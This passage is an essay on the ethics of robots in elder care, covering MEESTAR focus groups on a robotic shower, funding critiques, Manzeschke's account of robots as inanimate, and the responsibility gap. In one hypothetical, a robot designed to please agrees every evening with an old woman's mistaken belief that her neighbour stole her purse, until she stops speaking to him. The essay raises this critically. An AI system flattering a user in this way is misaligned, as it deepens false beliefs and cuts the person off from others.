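In *A robotic shower system*, Klein and Schlömer (2017) used MEESTAR in the European project I-SUPPORT. The planned system had a motorised chair to help people sit down and stand up, and a soft robotic arm to wash them. Users would control it by voice, gesture or remote control. Klein and Schlömer held four focus groups with 14 older people and 9 professional carers. The participants saw pictures and a cardboard mock-up but did not take a shower.

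In three of the groups, 11 older people and 9 carers each had three sticky dots to mark the dimensions they considered most important for the system. The older people used 30 of their 33 dots.

| Dimension | Older people (11) | Carers (9) | Total (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Safety | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Privacy | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Self-conception | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Justice | 1 | 6 | 7 |
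| Care | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Participation | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both groups put self-determination first. For the older people, this mainly meant choosing when and how long to shower. Some preferred the machine because they could wash in private, while others wanted a person. They ranked self-conception second, wanting equipment that was easy to control and did not make them look frail. The carers, who gave justice six dots, wanted everyone who needed such a shower to get one, and some worried that the shower would be used to save on staff.

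A dimension with few dots could still be essential. The older people gave safety only three, but in discussion they treated it as indispensable. The carers gave care a single dot, but they described doing much more during a shower than washing someone. They spot pressure sores early and talk to people who may see nobody else that day. They also get people to do what they still can, such as washing their own face. A robot that did everything could therefore give someone more choice but leave them less able to look after themselves.

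The older people placed the shower at level II on all seven dimensions, which means they thought its problems were manageable. That is encouraging for the developers, but the participants were judging a cardboard model. Klein and Schlömer also had the impression that the definitions of the dimensions blurred as the sessions went on, because they were not in everyday language. Three hours were too tiring for some participants, especially those who lived in a nursing home. The method produced useful demands, such as an emergency stop and sensors that recognise falls, but the uniform level II rating is weaker evidence of how acceptable the shower is.

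### Ethics inside funded projects

The research ministry paid for the study that produced MEESTAR, and the intended participants are already developing a system. This invites an objection that critics have raised against publicly funded ethics research in general. Since the Human Genome Project in the 1990s, funders have often attached studies of ethical, legal and social questions to large research programmes. Kehl reports the criticism that these studies are too far removed from the development to influence it, and that they depend too much on its money to question it. He quotes the bioethicist Christoph Rehmann-Sutter, who saw a danger that such studies would become "a kind of social lubricant" for new technology.

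Rehmann-Sutter was not writing about MEESTAR, which Kehl counts among the newer methods that try to bring ethics into design. But Kehl makes the related complaint that society has hardly discussed whether to use technology in care, while research programmes already discuss how to use it. In a MEESTAR workshop, the participants largely supply the moral standards, and the ethicist acts more as a mediator than as a referee. Kehl wants a wider public debate that also considers non-technical solutions, because economic interests could otherwise determine the direction too early.

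The best reply is that MEESTAR lets a group reject a system. Level IV means that nobody should use the system, and one guiding question is whether a problem is serious enough to abandon it entirely. Benefits earn no credit, so a developer cannot make up for a serious fault by promising relief for nurses. Ethicists who take part early can also change a design while changes still cost little. Manzeschke and colleagues themselves call for thinking about other ways to help old people live well at home.

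This answers the charge that the method can only approve, but it does not fully answer Kehl. People whose jobs depend on a project have a reason to rate a system at level II when an outsider might rate it at level IV. Even a scrupulous group judges only the system it is given, so it can reject a robotic shower but cannot decide to spend the money on two more carers. The call for other options appears in the study's outlook on further research, and no step of the workshop requires anyone to examine them.

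The 2015 lecture suggests documenting the evaluations so that others in the field can learn from them. If the ministry published these records, including those for any projects stopped or changed because of a level III or IV rating, outsiders could check how often the ethical evaluations had affected projects.

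## What a robot is to the person it serves

A group using MEESTAR can grade a robotic shower without asking what kind of thing it is, because everyone sees it as equipment. That is harder with a machine that has a face and answers when spoken to. In his 2019 talk to the German Ethics Council, Manzeschke asked what people encounter in such a robot. He warned that he would rush through the theory and simplify it almost negligently, and several steps of the argument are very short.

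### Living bodies and made ones

Manzeschke starts from the work of Helmut Plessner, a German philosopher and zoologist who compared plants, animals and human beings in *Die Stufen des Organischen und der Mensch* (1928). According to Plessner, a living body produces and maintains its own boundary. Skin, for example, grows, closes after a cut and controls what passes through it. A stone just ends where the air begins, and cutting it gives it a new edge.

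Manzeschke concludes that living beings have their purpose in their own existence, while a robot, like a chair, has only the purpose that people give it. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger seems to be looking after itself, but it does so because its makers wanted clean floors.

Human beings can also step back and look at themselves living, which Plessner calls their "eccentric" position. They live in three worlds. The outer world consists of bodies in space and time. The inner world is a person's relation to themselves, which they experience through the body as they feel it. The shared world is the social world that sustains people and that they contribute to. An old woman's bed belongs to the outer world, the ache in her hip to the inner world, and her daughter's visit to the shared world.

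As an inanimate body, a robot belongs to the outer world. But if it turns its head towards the person it serves and replies, it also communicates with her physically, and she may meet it in the shared world. In the transcript from Deutscher Ethikrat, Manzeschke says that a robot can belong to both. How people place the robot changes what they expect of it. Someone who sees it as an object expects it to work, while someone who sees it as a companion may also expect loyalty.

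People breed and train guide dogs for a purpose, yet nobody concludes that a guide dog has no life of its own. A robot differs because its only ends are those people gave it.

### Assistance, relationship and cooperation

Manzeschke then describes an "ABC" of ways to deal with robots: *Assistenz* (assistance), *Beziehung* (relationship) and *Cooperation*. Assistance, in which a robot performs the function of helping without a human helper, raises the fewest questions. A robot that hands over a cup or steadies someone walking applies the physics of bodies, and people can judge it by how well it works.

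A person's relationship with a robot begins when the robot offers social and emotional interaction. Manzeschke says such a robot is no longer just a tool, because it also affects the people who use it. Its behaviour conveys a view of them. For example, a robot that speaks to a retired judge in a nursery voice treats her as a child, even if its makers didn't intend it to.

In cooperation, the robot seems to work alongside a person. The research ministry had been promoting the term "cooperation partner", and Manzeschke asked what people would have to recognise such partners *as*. On his slide about cooperation, he compares it to working with a "living being" of unclear status, although he had classed robots as inanimate a few slides earlier.

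When asked in the discussion what intention a robot has when it cooperates, Manzeschke answered that intention means directing one's consciousness at something, which robots do not do. Sensor data trigger sequences of actions that can vary, so a robot is more flexible than an automaton that repeats one routine, but the intentions belong to its designers. When a nurse and a lifting robot get a man out of bed, only the nurse wants him to be up, so "cooperation" is a loose word for their well-coordinated movement.

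Helmut Becker, a developer in the audience, took this as a slight on his profession and pointed out that developers are not robots. Manzeschke explained that he had meant only the machines. He added that what a robot does is not the same as what people write into it, so anyone who wants to understand it has to ask who is behind it and what they want. Mark Schweda, a medical ethicist from Oldenburg who also spoke in the session, noted that developers unintentionally build in assumptions about old age.

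### The argument from recognition

Manzeschke's main objection to treating a robot as a social partner takes him only a few sentences. It has three premises:

1. In social relations, people normally let each other count as ends in themselves.
2. Doing this requires an inner life.
3. A robot has no inner life.

A robot therefore cannot give a person this recognition. Manzeschke is more tentative on the slide, where he puts a question mark after the word.

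People often fall short of the first premise. A nurse with six minutes to wash a patient may treat him as a task. But he can reproach her for it, and she can see that he is right, so the premise holds as a standard. It fits animals less well. A cat probably does not regard its owner as an end in herself, yet many people who live alone would call their cat company. A man with advanced dementia may no longer be able to recognise anyone in this sense, but his wife still has a relationship with him. So mutual recognition cannot be a condition of every relationship worth having.

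Against the second premise, one could say that recognition lies in conduct. A robot that asks a woman before touching her and stops when she says no behaves as a respectful nurse would. Manzeschke's remarks about intention suggest the reply that this respect comes from the engineers who programmed the robot to stop. This seems right, and it means that people can show recognition through a machine, as they can through a ramp at a library entrance. But the engineers were thinking of users in general and did not know of this particular woman.

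Manzeschke mostly takes the third premise for granted. According to Caritas' *Ein Roboter ist ein Roboter*, a report on another of his talks, he wants to reserve the words "thinking", "feeling" and "willing" for human beings and finds even "artificial intelligence" misleading. But restricting how we use these words cannot settle what goes on inside a machine, and taken literally, the restriction would deny feelings to dogs. The premise hardly needs defending for a robot seal, since nothing in its construction suggests an inner life. Applying it to every future machine would require a further argument.

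### One-sided or harmful

The social ethicist Alexandra Kaiser-Duliba of the University of Lucerne makes a stronger case in zur debatte's *Die Pflegedimension zwischen Notstand und technologischer Verheißung* (2026). She relies on the French philosopher Paul Ricœur, for whom people become themselves through others. On this view, a suffering person appeals to the carer, the carer responds, and the encounter changes them both. A robot seal reacts to pressure on a sensor, no matter who is stroking it. A robot may know a person's name and favourite songs, but Kaiser-Duliba insists that being "personalised" in this way does not mean the system does justice to the person.

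She grants that such robots can calm people with dementia and awaken memories, but she does not regard this as dignified care. She sees a danger of treating patients like children or as mere objects to be kept quiet. She also thinks carers lose something, because a nurse who puts a robot in a restless patient's bed when she could have held his hand gives up the chance to respond to him herself.

The person's interchangeability explains well what a robot's company lacks, but it shows only that the company is one-sided. It makes no difference to a novel who reads it either, and reading harms nobody. Showing harm requires a further claim about the circumstances, for instance that the person is deceived or that the robot replaces people.

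Deception is a real problem in dementia care because some patients cannot tell the robot seal from a live animal. If a woman would feel humiliated to learn that she had been comforting a machine, the comfort she got from it involved an indignity she had not agreed to. Another woman may know that the seal is a toy and enjoy it anyway.

Most people seem to worry more about replacement. In a survey that the council's chair, Peter Dabrock, cited at the conference, 80.8 per cent expected care robots to leave people in need of care with less human attention. *Soziale Roboter, Empathie und Emotionen* answers a similar worry by arguing that the harm would arise only if people had nothing but the robot, and that the robot can also prompt people to talk to each other. Andreas Kruse, a gerontologist on the council, took much the same view. He had helped develop tablet computers for people with dementia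 and reported that patients and relatives clearly got on better when they used them together. But he rejected the idea of sitting an old woman in front of a small robot and leaving her to interact with it.

Manzeschke's conclusion is closer to Kruse's than to Kaiser-Duliba's. Caritas reports him as saying that robots in dementia care are not unethical in principle, but that a home must not use them mainly to keep people quiet and should state openly what it uses them for. The harm in Kaiser-Duliba's example comes from the nurse's absence, and the same seal on a table between two residents might get them talking.

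### Company that never objects

Manzeschke has a second worry about robot company, which would remain even if nobody were deceived or left alone. Engineers build these machines to adapt to their users, whereas other people disagree, want something else or are in a bad mood, and dealing with them is part of how a person matures. He asked whether machines might have to offer some resistance too, since people could no longer mature in a world without any.

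He returned to this at the end of the discussion, when the moderator mentioned the philosopher Ernst Bloch's picture of old age as a time of overview and occasional harvest. Manzeschke said that people get there through crises. He added that nobody should create artificial ones in old age, but that removing every difficulty doesn't help people either.

This is doubtful as a general claim about old age. A woman of 88 with a bad hip who has buried most of her friends already faces enough resistance, and she loses nothing valuable if a machine makes it easier to get out of bed. The worry is more convincing for conversation. Suppose she comes to believe that her neighbour has stolen her purse. A friend might doubt it and help her look behind the sofa, but a robot designed to please might agree with her every evening until she stopped speaking to the neighbour.

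Engineers could program a robot to contradict the old woman it serves. But somebody would have to decide how often and about what, and a machine that argues with her for her own good soon becomes paternalistic. Endter, who had spoken before Manzeschke, pointed out that monitoring systems already urge people to walk a few more steps or train their memory. She wanted old people to be free to be inactive. A friend's objection differs from a programmed response because the friend has a view of her own and may turn out to be wrong.

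### The picture of old age inside the machine

Endter's talk helps to explain what robots convey to their users. She argued that developers who justify a robot by describing old age as a deficit also have to show that the robot will work, so they describe the same old people as competent and keen to use it. These descriptions leave out people who neither need nor want a robot. They also leave out anyone who would simply like to play with one, because devices for old people nearly always have to train or protect them.

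Endter also noticed an odd difference in age between humanoid robots and their users. Robots such as Pepper look like children, and none look old. They keep looking young while their users age and fall ill.

Constanze Giese, a nurse and moral theologian in the audience, suspected age discrimination in the whole debate. She had heard of a hotel whose guests rejected robots that brought drinks at night, yet society, she said, expects old people to be grateful that anybody bothers with them at all. Manzeschke agreed. In his years as an ethicist on such projects, he had noticed that developing something for old people seems morally justified from the start because they are vulnerable. Developers can then create a market where none existed.

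Endter argued that robots need care themselves. People charge and repair them, adjust their own behaviour to what the robots can do, and make excuses when the robots fail. An audience member objected that robots need maintenance, not care. The objection is correct by Plessner's standard, because a robot has no good of its own that neglect could harm. Endter replied that she had wanted to draw attention to the patience, time and skill that people put into these machines. A nursing home has to find somebody to do this work, whether it is called care or maintenance.

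The work can have pleasant side effects. Schweda recalled a study by the sociologist Heidrun Mollenkopf in which users of a home assistance system particularly liked the regular visits from the person who serviced it. Helma Bleses, a nursing researcher in Fulda, told of a woman with dementia who had a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that her daughter steered remotely. The daughter asked her mother, who was usually the one being helped, to help guide it to its charging station, and the mother did so with obvious pleasure.

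### The responsibility gap

A robot cannot be held responsible for harm it does, and Manzeschke fears that nobody else will be either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004. Manzeschke distinguishes three layers that determine a care robot's behaviour. The maker first gives every robot in a series the same general installation. Somebody then adapts the robot to its user at home. The robot then keeps learning, and neither maker nor user knows exactly what it learns. The slide shows the first two layers as strings of ones and zeros and the third as a row of question marks.

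Imagine a robot that reminds a man to drink. Its maker has programmed it to learn when people respond to reminders, and a technician has entered the man's usual hours and how much he should drink. Over the spring, the robot detects that he ignores its morning reminders and gradually stops giving them before noon. In a July heatwave, he collapses. The maker never chose this schedule, the technician's settings were correct, and the man did not know that ignoring the reminders had changed when they came.

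Someone may still be responsible. The maker could not foresee this schedule, but could foresee that a robot which learns from refusals might fall silent, and could have set a minimum. The care service could have checked the log when the weather turned hot. Bendel (2019) argues in *Pflegeroboter aus ethischer Sicht* that moral responsibility falls on the maker, the operator, the carer or the patient, depending on the case. Johanniter's *Digitalisierung in der Pflege* holds that people cannot delegate ultimate moral responsibility to machines, but concedes that how such systems learn is partly opaque.

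Gerhard Wagner, a law professor who spoke in another session of the 2019 conference, thought existing law, above all product liability, was largely sufficient. He preferred to wait and see before calling for special legislation, though the session also discussed how hard it can be to say when a robot is defective. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive addresses part of this problem. It covers software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it was defective.

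Liability law can determine who pays the man's hospital bill, but it does not ensure that anybody checks the robot before the heatwave. Manzeschke's three layers show that the first two stages have an obvious person in charge, while the third has none unless somebody appoints one. Manzeschke does not think that this gap excuses anyone. He says that robots do not occur in nature, so people "stage" every encounter with them and are responsible for what it means.

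### Two opposite mistakes

People interpret robots through what they already know, mostly other people and animals. Manzeschke thinks this leads them into one of two errors. Some stress the likeness and fit the robot into familiar patterns too quickly, so they expect too much and end up disappointed. An example of such familiarity, mentioned at the same event as his Caritas talk, is the children who set a place at the table for the voice assistant Alexa. Others stress the strangeness, want nothing to do with the machine and never find out what it could do for them.

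Designers encourage the first error when they give a machine a human form it doesn't need. Manzeschke asked why a robot that only lifts people into bed or the bath should look human. Language encourages the error too. In the talk he calls robots *Wesen*, "beings", in the same sentence in which he warns against ascribing human attributes to them, and his essay with Reichel from the same year has "other helpful beings" in its title.

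Manzeschke therefore wants a new vocabulary. As a first step, he speaks of "robotics in care" and avoids "care robots", a compound that suggests a machine that cares. Bendel finds this objection unnecessary, because an industrial robot is a robot in industry and nobody thinks that it does all the work there. Bendel is right about how German compounds work, but *Pflegeroboter* is easier to misunderstand, because "industry" names a sector while *Pflege* also names what a nurse does for a patient. The misunderstanding is not serious for people who work with the machines every day, and Manzeschke himself had used *Pflegeroboter* in the title of his slides in 2017.

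Manzeschke asks people to clarify first what robots are, then what social and moral status follows, and only then how to deal with them. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh disputed this order in *Robot Rights?* (2010). He argued that nobody can verify whether another being has the inner properties that supposedly earn it moral consideration, so its moral standing comes from the relations in which people encounter it. In many countries, for example, people bury their dogs and eat their pigs, although they have never established a difference in inner life that would justify this.

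Coeckelbergh describes well how people come to treat things as they do. His view is less suitable as a guide to how they *should* treat them, which matters in care, because manufacturers can shape the relation between a person and a robot. If large eyes and a soft coat were enough to raise a robot's standing, a company could obtain moral consideration for its product through design alone. A woman's attachment to a robot seal gives the staff a reason not to take it away without warning, but that reason concerns her feelings and would apply equally to a photograph or a doll.

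In 2019 Manzeschke wanted the status of robots settled quickly, before people did too many other things with them. This is difficult in practice because philosophers rarely settle such questions quickly, and nursing homes have to make decisions about robots in the meantime. They can use MEESTAR for this, since a group does not need to agree on what a robot is to ask whether it deceives a resident or keeps visitors away.
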